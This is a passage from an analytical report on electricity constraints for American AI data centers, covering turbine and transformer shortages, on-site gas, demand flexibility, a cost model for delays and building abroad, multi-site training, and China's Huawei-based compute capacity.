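Turbine manufacturers have since sold all their production slots through 2030. Buyers have turned to piston engines, which utilities rarely want and more than a dozen companies can make. The engine maker INNIO plans to expand production from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. The big turbine makers are more cautious about expanding because they have been through two busts. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, before orders collapsed, and its successor now promises only 24 GW a year.

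A power plant for a site with 1 GW of chips and servers costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the site could earn that back in 20 days by selling access to AI models. They assume very high revenue, $100 billion a year per gigawatt, but at the Carnegie model's $24 billion it would still take less than three months. The plant's cost is therefore a minor obstacle once a developer has a customer, but it can be a serious one before that, because lenders want to see a signed customer and customers want to see equipment on order.

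Reliability costs more at a site without a grid connection, since the plant needs spare machines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of chips and servers and 2.3 GW of engines. Cooling on the hottest days raises the need by 40–50%, and spare engines add another 10–17%. Taking the middle of both ranges:

1.4 GW × 1.45 × 1.135 ≈ 2.3 GW

The American grid is available 99.93% of the time, so an average customer loses power for about six hours a year. Some AI companies now accept much lower reliability. Many of the data centers that Meta builds for itself have no backup generators and are designed for 99% availability, which allows 88 hours of outages a year. Outages are easier to accept for training than for most other work because a training run can restart from its last saved copy.

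Training is harder on the power plant because thousands of chips start and stop calculating at the same moment, which makes demand jump up and down. At SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, enough to wear out turbine shafts, and the company had to install large batteries to smooth demand. Nobody has kept an off-grid plant of several gigawatts running for years under a load like this.

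Permits and pipelines have delayed some of the largest projects. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year generally needs a full federal review, which can take years. The developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico split their gas turbines into two plants and asked for a limit of 248.9 tons at one of them. After state regulators objected and the public sent about 7,155 comments, the developers withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. In August 2026 the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceedings. The pipeline for the site missed its August deadline, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect gas before April 2027.

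Shackelford County shows how quickly a project can be built in a state with easier permitting. OpenAI and Oracle ordered the engines in October 2025, and by September 2026 the campus was about to start operating. That took about a third of the three years that a data center might wait for a grid connection in a typical American region. Texas is faster partly because developers there can build a pipeline with approval mainly from one state agency.

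### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels with batteries need no air permit, pipeline or turbine. The white paper *Offgrid AI* argues that they could power AI data centers quickly, and Horton agrees for sites of about 100 MW. Horton thinks they would fail at sites of 1 GW or more because any large private network needs custom-made high-voltage transformers, which take five years or more to arrive.

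The objection would apply equally to gas. But if every gigawatt-scale private network had to wait five years for transformers, the campus in Shackelford County could not have been ready a year after OpenAI ordered the engines. Developers can evidently avoid this wait by buying early or using many small generators.

Another difficulty, according to Holbrook and colleagues, is that ordinary circuit breakers may not detect a short circuit in a system powered by solar panels and batteries. When a cable short-circuits, a turbine or engine produces five to ten times its normal current, and this surge opens the circuit breaker. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that limit the surge to between 1.2 and 2 times normal. Extra equipment can fix this but adds cost. The data center developer Crusoe is trying an off-grid system with the battery company Redwood, while Google uses solar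 power and batteries on a very large scale but keeps those sites connected to the grid.

### Cutting back for a few hours

The cheapest new supply may be the idle power plants that the grid already has. A study from Duke University in February 2025 estimated that the American grid could serve nearly 100 GW of new demand if power use fell by 0.5% over the year, according to Mother Jones (2025). The cuts would be planned in advance and last less than three hours on average. For one data center, the annual total is:

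0.5% × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours at full power

Smaller cuts would achieve most of the same result. A reduction of 0.25% would free 76 GW, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The first few hours of cuts free the most capacity because the highest peaks in demand are rare and short.

The financial case looks strong. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW data center would lose about $12 million by giving up 0.5% of a year's output, compared with $543 million by opening a year late. A data center with batteries or generators wouldn't have to stop its chips.

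Yet few data centers have such arrangements. Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could easily free tens of gigawatts, but they remain cautious about the next few years. Cloud companies sell their customers uninterrupted service, and utilities need to be sure that a data center will cut back when told to, since a refusal could cause a blackout. The Duke estimate also covers only generation, so a flexible data center in Northern Virginia would still need a power line and a substation with room for it.

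Texas has gone furthest. Since July 2026, ERCOT has had a procedure for connecting a flexible data center at its full size before new lines are ready. Until they are, ERCOT can order the data center to reduce its demand, for example from 150 MW to 100 MW. Under another option, a campus that needs 1,000 MW and has its own power plant could promise never to take more than 100 MW from the grid.

In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM cut off large electricity users that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

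### Epoch AI's argument and the reply

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky made a similar case in July 2026, concluding that American supply will probably keep up with data centers. He writes that American power generation had stagnated for decades, but so had demand, and stable electricity prices suggest that supply was adequate. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too. It can use gas turbines, as the builders of Colossus did when they opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days, or solar power, or agree to use less power at peak times.

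The stable price is weak evidence, since it shows only that the industry could meet demand that hardly grew. The point about money is better, but Horton replies convincingly that paying more can't produce another transformer if the factories are full. Colossus was built quickly partly because few others wanted mobile turbines at the time, and this approach takes longer as more companies try it.

Manufacturers could expand, but they are wary after the last boom. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005. Demand then collapsed, and the transformer maker ABB closed factories and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff. Horton therefore wants AI companies to invest in the supply chain now if they expect to keep growing in the 2030s.

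Buyers can get turbines sooner by paying for someone else's place in the queue. One buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. A premium like that cuts the wait for delivery from about five years to two. Resale lets an AI company get a turbine before a utility does, but it doesn't increase the number of turbines made. Ostrovsky can therefore be right that AI companies will find power while Horton is right that the country will run short. Other customers would bear the shortage through higher bills or a less reliable supply.

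Horton also underestimates how much the industry has already built. American AI data centers had about 22 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, while the article has them growing from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, like the forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI that Huq (2025) reported. Horton cites Bloomberg's finding that only a third of the 12 GW planned for 2026 was under construction, but SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction by satellite, calls such reports overblown and expects American data centers of all kinds to add 21 GW that year.

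### A sum for 2030

American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030, according to Ostrovsky. That is 78 GW more than they had at the end of 2025.

Firm capacity on the grid should grow by 15 GW a year at first and 20 GW a year at the end, or about 88 GW in total, but some of that will go to homes and factories. Orders for on-site gas generation total 75 GW. If all of it went to American sites, it would power about 46 GW of chips and servers at the Shackelford ratio of engines to chips. Flexibility could in theory free 76 GW. The total depends heavily on how much of each source AI companies can use, so the table gives a cautious and a generous guess.

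| Source | Cautious | Generous | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firm grid capacity | 29 GW | 59 GW | AI gets one third or two thirds |
| On-site gas | 23 GW | 46 GW | Half or all of the orders get built |
| Flexibility | 8 GW | 38 GW | A tenth or half of the potential |
| Total | 60 GW | 143 GW | Need: 78 GW |

The table leaves out off-grid solar because nobody has yet shown that it works at this scale. In the cautious case the United States falls 18 GW short, so about a fifth of the 100 GW would have to wait, go abroad or never get built. In the generous case there is more than enough power. The three shares are guesses, but the table shows that no single source is enough in the cautious case, and that on-site gas and flexibility together matter about as much as the grid.

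Demand is the bigger uncertainty. Going from 22 GW to 100 GW in five years means growing 1.35-fold a year, but AI's need for power has recently grown about 1.8-fold a year. At that pace, American AI would reach 100 GW in mid-2028.

Power would then run short in 2027, when AI data centers would need about 31 GW more. The grid will add some 15 GW of firm capacity for all its customers that year. If on-site plants double from 3 GW to 6 GW, the two sources together will add 18 GW, even if AI data centers get all of the new grid capacity. The remaining 13 GW would have to come from flexible data centers or from grid operators willing to run with thinner reserves, or growth will slow. Power is therefore likely to limit the pace of the American buildout in 2027 and 2028, before the gas plants now on order arrive in large numbers. It is less likely to stop the United States from reaching 100 GW by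 2030.

### What the federal government has changed

In April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government use purchases and financial support to expand production needed for national defense. One covers grid equipment and its supply chains, and the other covers large energy projects. Federal purchase commitments could in principle reassure transformer makers who fear another bust. But a new factory takes years to build, and waits of five years or more were still common in October.

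The determinations have a military purpose besides AI. PJM's region contains 55% of American titanium capacity and 31% of steel capacity, and planned data centers there would need power equal to about 30% of the region's 2025 summer peak demand. Sofi warns that in a major war, factories making munitions and drones would need more power from the same grid.

FERC has done more to change the rules, though few data centers can have benefited yet. In June 2026 it accepted PJM's plan for a ten-month fast track for power plants. Less than a week later it ordered regional grid operators to address its concerns about how they connect large users. FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But one commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators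 failed to address its concerns, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

Five grid operators responded to FERC in November with different plans for connecting large loads (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand and on data centers that bring their own generation. If FERC approves the plans, they could shorten the studies from 2027 on, but they won't shorten the wait for transformers.

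Data centers could also be built on federal land. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants, and found that most had moderate potential. The three best were Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas; the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri; and Stargate, a private project in Texas. The best sites are strong because of infrastructure they already have. Companies had already chosen the Stargate site for themselves, so federal ownership seems to offer no great advantage in power. Federal sites have so far added little to frontier training, and the record-holders of 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, are both private.

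### States and neighbors

States have more direct power than Washington over what gets built, and they have used it both to encourage building and to restrict it. In September 2026, Texas regulators softened their planned rules for large electricity users by dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). That makes Texas more attractive to serious developers but keeps speculative connection requests cheap.

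New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to protect residents from paying for power lines and other equipment that data centers might never use. The direct effect on frontier training is probably small because none of the largest AI sites is in New York, and developers turned away there can build in Texas or Indiana. A federal moratorium would block them in every state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one for data centers above 20 MW, but Congress has not passed it.

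Local opposition has so far had more effect on individual projects than on the buildout as a whole. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for fuel cells at an Amazon data center. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked near xAI's Colossus 1 data center after its gas turbines arrived. xAI put the turbines for its next site across the state line in Mississippi, where officials let them run for up to a year without an air permit and then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant.

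Electricity bills may be a harder obstacle to avoid than air permits. In March 2026 the big technology companies signed a White House pledge to supply or buy the power they need and pay for the infrastructure that serves them. But, as Sofi points out, no single authority can decide who pays if the forecast demand never arrives, because federal regulators oversee wholesale markets and states oversee household bills. Wholesale power prices in PJM's region were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. The market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, though some analysts blame PJM's forecasts instead.

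## Whether late power sends training abroad

A company whose American site will get power late can wait, look for power elsewhere in the United States, or build in another country. The most detailed estimate of what these choices are worth comes from the financial model behind the Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 paper.

### How the Carnegie model works

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modeled a new 100 MW data center that a hyperscaler pays for with its own cash and fills with Nvidia GB200 chips. They calculated its value in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

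Revenue starts at $10 an hour for each chip, slightly below the lowest public rental price in May 2026, and the chips are busy 70% of the time. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of power to chips, 100 MW runs about 42,000 of them, so a month's revenue is roughly:

42,000 chips × 730 hours × 70% × $10 ≈ $215 million

The model's figure is a little under $200 million. If the owner uses the chips to train its own AI models, the same sum counts as rent it would otherwise have paid. Rents fall as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the hardware every four years.

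The model then subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. Chips cost about the same everywhere, but construction costs, power prices and tax rules differ by country. The model discounts later cash flows by 6% a year, after inflation. After twelve years of operation, it adds a final value of eight times the average annual operating earnings. For the American site, the total is about $10 billion.

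The model also needs each country's time to power, measured from the point when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of electricity. The paper gives these estimates:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. Every site then takes another year to reach full capacity. The estimates leave out the time needed to find land and get early permits, and they assume a favorable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States.

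Each figure is the average of a case where the developer waits for the grid and one where it runs gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection is ready. In the United States, waiting for the grid takes 30 months and starting with on-site power takes 18, so an American developer with its own generators can open sooner than the average Emirati site.

The American estimate is the most reliable. It starts from 20 projects in Epoch AI's database, which averaged 13 months for on-site power and 25 for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each average because queues have grown and the database may overrepresent fast projects. Without that adjustment, the overall American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's. The Emirati figure depends heavily on a single project, Stargate UAE, which was unfinished at the time. It is therefore unclear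 whether the US or the UAE is faster, but Germany is so far behind both that errors of a few months wouldn't change its position.

### The cost of a delay

The model shows how much value an American site would lose from various changes:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
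| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

On these figures, a company should accept twice the usual American electricity price if that gets it power a year sooner.

Nearly all of the loss from a delay comes from discounting. If the whole $10 billion simply arrived a year later, its present value would fall by:

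$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million

This is close to the model's figure of $543 million. The model assumes that a late data center is the same business starting a year later, and that the company also postpones most of its chip spending.

That assumption probably understates the cost of delay to a frontier developer. A company that already has the chips would lose close to a year's revenue, about $2.4 billion, during the most valuable of the hardware's four years. It would also fall behind its competitors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how better models bring in customers and help build the next generation, but a calculation based on rental prices can't capture much of those benefits.

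### A late American site or a foreign one on time

With every country on its usual schedule, the model ranks the UAE first, 3.5% above the United States. If the American site is a year late and the Emirati one is on time, their values are:

UAE: $10,000 million × 1.035 = $10,350 million

United States: $10,000 million − $543 million = $9,457 million

The company would gain about $890 million by choosing the UAE. Most costs grow in proportion to a site's size, so the gain for a 1 GW site would be close to $9 billion.

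Finland, Canada and India rank below an American site that opens on time but above one that opens a year late, so moving to any of them would gain the company less than $543 million per 100 MW. The remaining five countries rank below even the late American site.

| Scenario | Change in the ranking |
|---|---|
| United States nine months faster | Rises from second to first |
| United States a year slower | Falls from second to fifth |
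| India a year faster | Rises from fifth to second |
| UAE 18 months slower | Falls from first to fourth |

These rankings leave out India's proposed tax holiday, which could lift India above the United States. They also leave out the war with Iran. A prolonged war would make a site in the UAE worth 7.8% less than an American one, and less even than an American site that opened a year late.

The company also has to know about the delay early. Suppose an American site was due to open 24 months after approval and will now open after 36. A new site in the UAE takes 22 months, so the company must have an approved project there by month 14 to gain anything. Utilities often announce delays later than that, when transformers fail to arrive. By then, only a foreign site that is already built or nearly built would help.

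Most American companies have built in the United States, although the UAE's lead should make them prefer it even when their power at home is on time. There were few Emirati sites, and exporting the chips required American approval. Companies may also have judged that the security risks and the trouble of working abroad outweighed the financial gain from moving, which is 3.5% of a site's value without a delay. A year's delay raises that gain to about 9%, which would change the decision only for companies that value those drawbacks at between 3.5% and 9%.

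### Testing the model

The model leaves out China, but this matters less than it seems because American developers can't simply take their best chips there. China is therefore hardly an option when their power at home is late. Fast construction also doesn't guarantee much compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee.

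The size of the model's data center is a bigger limitation. The largest AI sites passed 100 MW in mid-2024, and the largest in late 2026 is about twelve times that size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are probably right that the cost per megawatt changes little with size, since most of the money goes to servers. But a utility that can find 100 MW quickly may need years to find 1,000 MW.

The UAE's speed advantage disappears at larger sizes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. Land clearing for Stargate UAE began in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 1 GW for chips and servers, or about 1.4 GW with cooling, in January 2028. That would take just over two and a half years, which is within the range of the tracked sites.

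Revenue matters more than any difference between countries. A 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to the value of a site, so the UAE's 3.5% advantage is worth only about 2% of revenue. The model assumes that a chip earns the same in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Google and Amazon charged for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. If newer chips had the same premium, South Korean sites would gain almost 40% in value and move from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

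The model assumes that revenue is the same wherever the chips are, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to decide where to serve customers. The assumption suits training fairly well, even though the model's prices come from the rental market, because an hour of training is worth the same to the developer in any location.

### Where the largest sites are

In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed these as the largest operating AI data centers, measured by IT power, which excludes cooling:

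| Site | Place | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 had retaken the lead from New Carlisle during the month. The largest sites under construction are also in the United States. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2 each to have between 1.5 and 2.3 GW by 2028. Stargate UAE would then have less than half of Fairwater's power. In April 2026, OpenAI's partners were working on six American Stargate sites besides Abilene, and Epoch AI projected that the program would have more than 9 GW by 2029.

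Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American, but a large foreign site could be missing. The customs data discussed earlier, which don't depend on finding buildings, also put most new compute in the United States.

American companies have often responded to slow grids by choosing another state. Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, while Virginia and Ohio have seven each. Companies have also turned to on-site power, which they expect to use at about 30% of planned American data centers, according to a count by the research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The operator of the Abilene site got a permit for its gas turbines eleven days after applying, and the site's first phase was running about sixteen months after construction began. New Carlisle had nearly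 500 MW within eighteen months.

American sites can also be late. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 GW of total power in May 2026. In late November its total was only about 0.8 GW, estimated by adding a typical 20% for cooling to its 676 MW. Meta kept building there despite the delay.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, also forecast that companies will keep adding sites where the grid is strained, including Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. They used language models to infer company plans from corporate reports, policy documents and news, so their forecast is much weaker evidence than the satellite images.

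### Projects abroad

Stargate UAE, the most advanced American project abroad, has kept to its schedule so far. In May 2025 the companies behind it promised 200 MW in 2026, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). On December 8, 2026, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete, eighteen months after land clearing began. If the chips start running right away, that is four months faster than the Carnegie model's estimate. New Carlisle got more than twice as much power in the same time.

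Other projects have done worse. A similar data center in Ajman, also in the UAE, is more than a year late. In Northumberland, England, a 720 MW site should start operating in 2030 and reach full size only in 2036. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW data center in Mumbai after buying the land. OpenAI has pulled back from all its Stargate sites abroad except the one in the UAE.

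Slow grids explain part of this. Transmission lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes can add years. A line meant to bring power to the Seoul region by 2019 is eight years behind schedule. Some developers are reportedly leaving Germany for Belgium because of the wait for a grid connection. So companies do cross borders to get power sooner, but in this example they are leaving Germany, which has one of the slowest grids in the model.

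The European Union's gigafactories, which are meant for frontier training, are late because of the European Commission's long planning process rather than late power. The European think tank interface puts their minimum size at 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so all five together might have only a third of the computing power Colossus 2 already has.

Far more capacity is planned outside the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It expects Europe to have another 21 GW by 2031. It still projects that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI power capacity that year, because American sites would grow at nearly the same rate. The forecast assumes that most of the European projects go ahead and describes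 the multi-gigawatt plans elsewhere as riskier.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model abroad?

No American frontier model is publicly known to have been trained outside the United States. Developers rarely disclose where they train their models, so a foreign training run could have gone unnoticed, but few foreign sites have been large enough for one.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it is based in London but uses its American parent's data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a few neighboring buildings, possibly all in New Albany, Ohio. The French developer Mistral might become a clearer exception. In early 2026 it invested in data centers in Sweden as well as France, though it could use the Swedish site for inference rather than training.

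The strongest candidate for frontier training abroad is DayOne Nusajaya, a campus in the Malaysian state of Johor, near Singapore. It had 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. That is about half the computing power Anthropic used for all purposes at the end of 2025. In January the campus had 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the world's largest site had in June 2025, so a developer could have trained a model close to the frontier there.

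Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya and doesn't name a user. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft and Oracle have a presence in Johor. Fortune (2025) attributes the boom there partly to language models, which don't have to be trained near their users.

If a Chinese company trains its models in Johor, Malaysia, it probably does so to use Nvidia chips that it can't lawfully import. Late power at home is an unlikely reason, because China has more electricity than its chips can use. Such a case would show that a developer can train a large model in data centers abroad, but it would be weak evidence that delays in getting power in the United States push training to other countries.

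### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can link several smaller sites. In ordinary training, the chips adjust the model's weights after each batch of text. With several sites, each one keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then exchange and combine their proposed adjustments so that every copy changes in the same way, a method called data parallelism.

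Google used this method over short distances for Gemini 2.5. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a developer could carry out a 10 GW training run this way. Its design has 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

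The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text hardly improves each adjustment to the weights. Epoch AI puts that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which means 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds.

After each batch, the sites have to exchange their results. The signal takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, and each adjustment takes up 16 bits:

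Distance: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds

Data: 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

The total is about 215 milliseconds, or 4.5% of the time spent on the batch. The 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site, and less if the sites start sending results before they finish calculating.

A link of 6 petabits per second carries thirty times as much data as MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, but it would add little to the budget. The fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

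Power is the weaker part of the design. The spare capacity of the 23 plants adds up to almost exactly 10 GW, which leaves no margin. Many of these plants run mainly when demand peaks, which is when the grid needs them. A linked run could shift work away from a strained site, but a heat wave across the eastern United States would strain many sites at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much power, and uses them to show roughly how much is available in the region.

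Smaller sites don't always get power quickly either. Epoch AI notes that grid requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that. To avoid that wait, the developer would have to use more, smaller sites, agree to draw less power at peak times, or generate power on site.

Linking sites has other drawbacks. A broken cable can interrupt the whole run, and the developer needs permits in many states. New training methods might also require more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and to link them when they need around 10 GW. Microsoft already plans a network for training across distant regions, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building connected sites of about a gigawatt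 each. Ten sites the size of New Carlisle would be enough for the 10 GW run, and the United States already has two that large.

The same method would work poorly between the United States and the Gulf. Over a cable with MAREA's capacity, each exchange in Epoch AI's design would take:

1,152 terabits ÷ 200 terabits per second ≈ 5.8 seconds

That is longer than the 4.8 seconds of calculation, so the run would take more than twice as long. Compressing the data or laying many more cables would help, but connecting sites within North America is much easier. A company short of power in Virginia could add sites in Texas or Canada without sending the whole run overseas.

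Some parts of frontier training need far less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Separate sites can generate these attempts, as well as artificial training data. Epoch AI expects such work to take up much of the compute in a run of this size. A developer short of power could therefore send part of its training abroad, although the foreign site would need a copy of the current weights.

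## Whether China can turn electricity into training capacity

China builds power plants much faster than the United States, but its AI developers have far fewer advanced chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says the electricity could help China narrow the gap. To do that, developers would have to make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, already builds its systems this way.

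### More chips in place of better ones

A developer divides a training run among many chips, so many weak chips can in principle match fewer strong ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough to work as one machine, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found that each Ascend had about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but that Huawei's system performed almost twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's. It drew 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues think China can accept the higher power use because it has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

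More chips also need more connections. Nvidia connects its 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, which Huawei connects with optical fiber and 6,912 transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. These optical parts increase power use and add more points where the system can fail.

Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, with up to 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't offer that for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Data traveling between distant chips has to share links with other traffic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on large systems, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast distant chips can exchange data.

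### Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei chips

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The figures behind this comparison come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*:

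| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 112,400 | About 440,000 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

To match Colossus 2 on paper, Huawei would need about 13.7 sites like Horinger:

Chips: 13.7 × 112,400 ≈ 1.54 million

Power: 13.7 × 170 MW ≈ 2,330 MW

Cost: 13.7 × $6.4 billion ≈ $88 billion

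That is 3.5 times as many chips as Colossus 2 has and about 2.5 times the power and the cost. China could easily supply the extra 1.4 GW, since it added about that much coal and other thermal capacity every week in 2025. The extra electricity would cost about $0.9 billion a year at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price in the Carnegie model. The extra capital cost is $52 billion. The main obstacle is chips, because the 1.54 million needed is slightly more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

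The comparison so far uses peak ratings, and Huawei's chips fall further behind in actual training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten Ascend chips. Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' theoretical computing power in a large training run, and communication delays, failures and restarts reduce the useful work further. At eight to ten Ascends per Nvidia chip, matching Colossus 2 would take 3.5 to 4.4 million Ascends. China could still provide the 5 to 7 GW they would draw, but Huawei made only about 2.3 million chips in 2025 and 2026 together.

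Failures become harder to manage as a cluster grows. If one chip in ten failed each year, counting cable failures, a cluster of 440,000 chips would have a failure every 12 minutes, and one of 1.54 million would have one every three and a half minutes. A single failed machine can delay thousands of others in a training run, so the developer needs software that can work around failures without stopping the run.

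The estimates for Chinese sites are less certain than those for Colossus 2. Satellite images show when a building at Horinger starts running, because spinning cooling fans leave colored traces, but they don't show which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the chips at Huawei's Wuhu campus and lowered its estimate of the campus's computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the campus's electrical power hardly changed. Even an error of that size in the computing estimate for Horinger would leave the site far behind Colossus 2.

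China also has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the Inner Mongolian campus, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2's total in June.

Newer Huawei chips may need even more electricity for the same amount of training. One building under construction at Horinger should open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The site now has about 480 per megawatt, and Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200. The 950DT's main improvement is in memory, which helps inference more than training. Cunningham estimates that it uses about a third as much energy per token as the 910C, matching Nvidia's GB300.

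### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's output on high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component. It looks at each source of memory and works out how many chips Huawei could make with it in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
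| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

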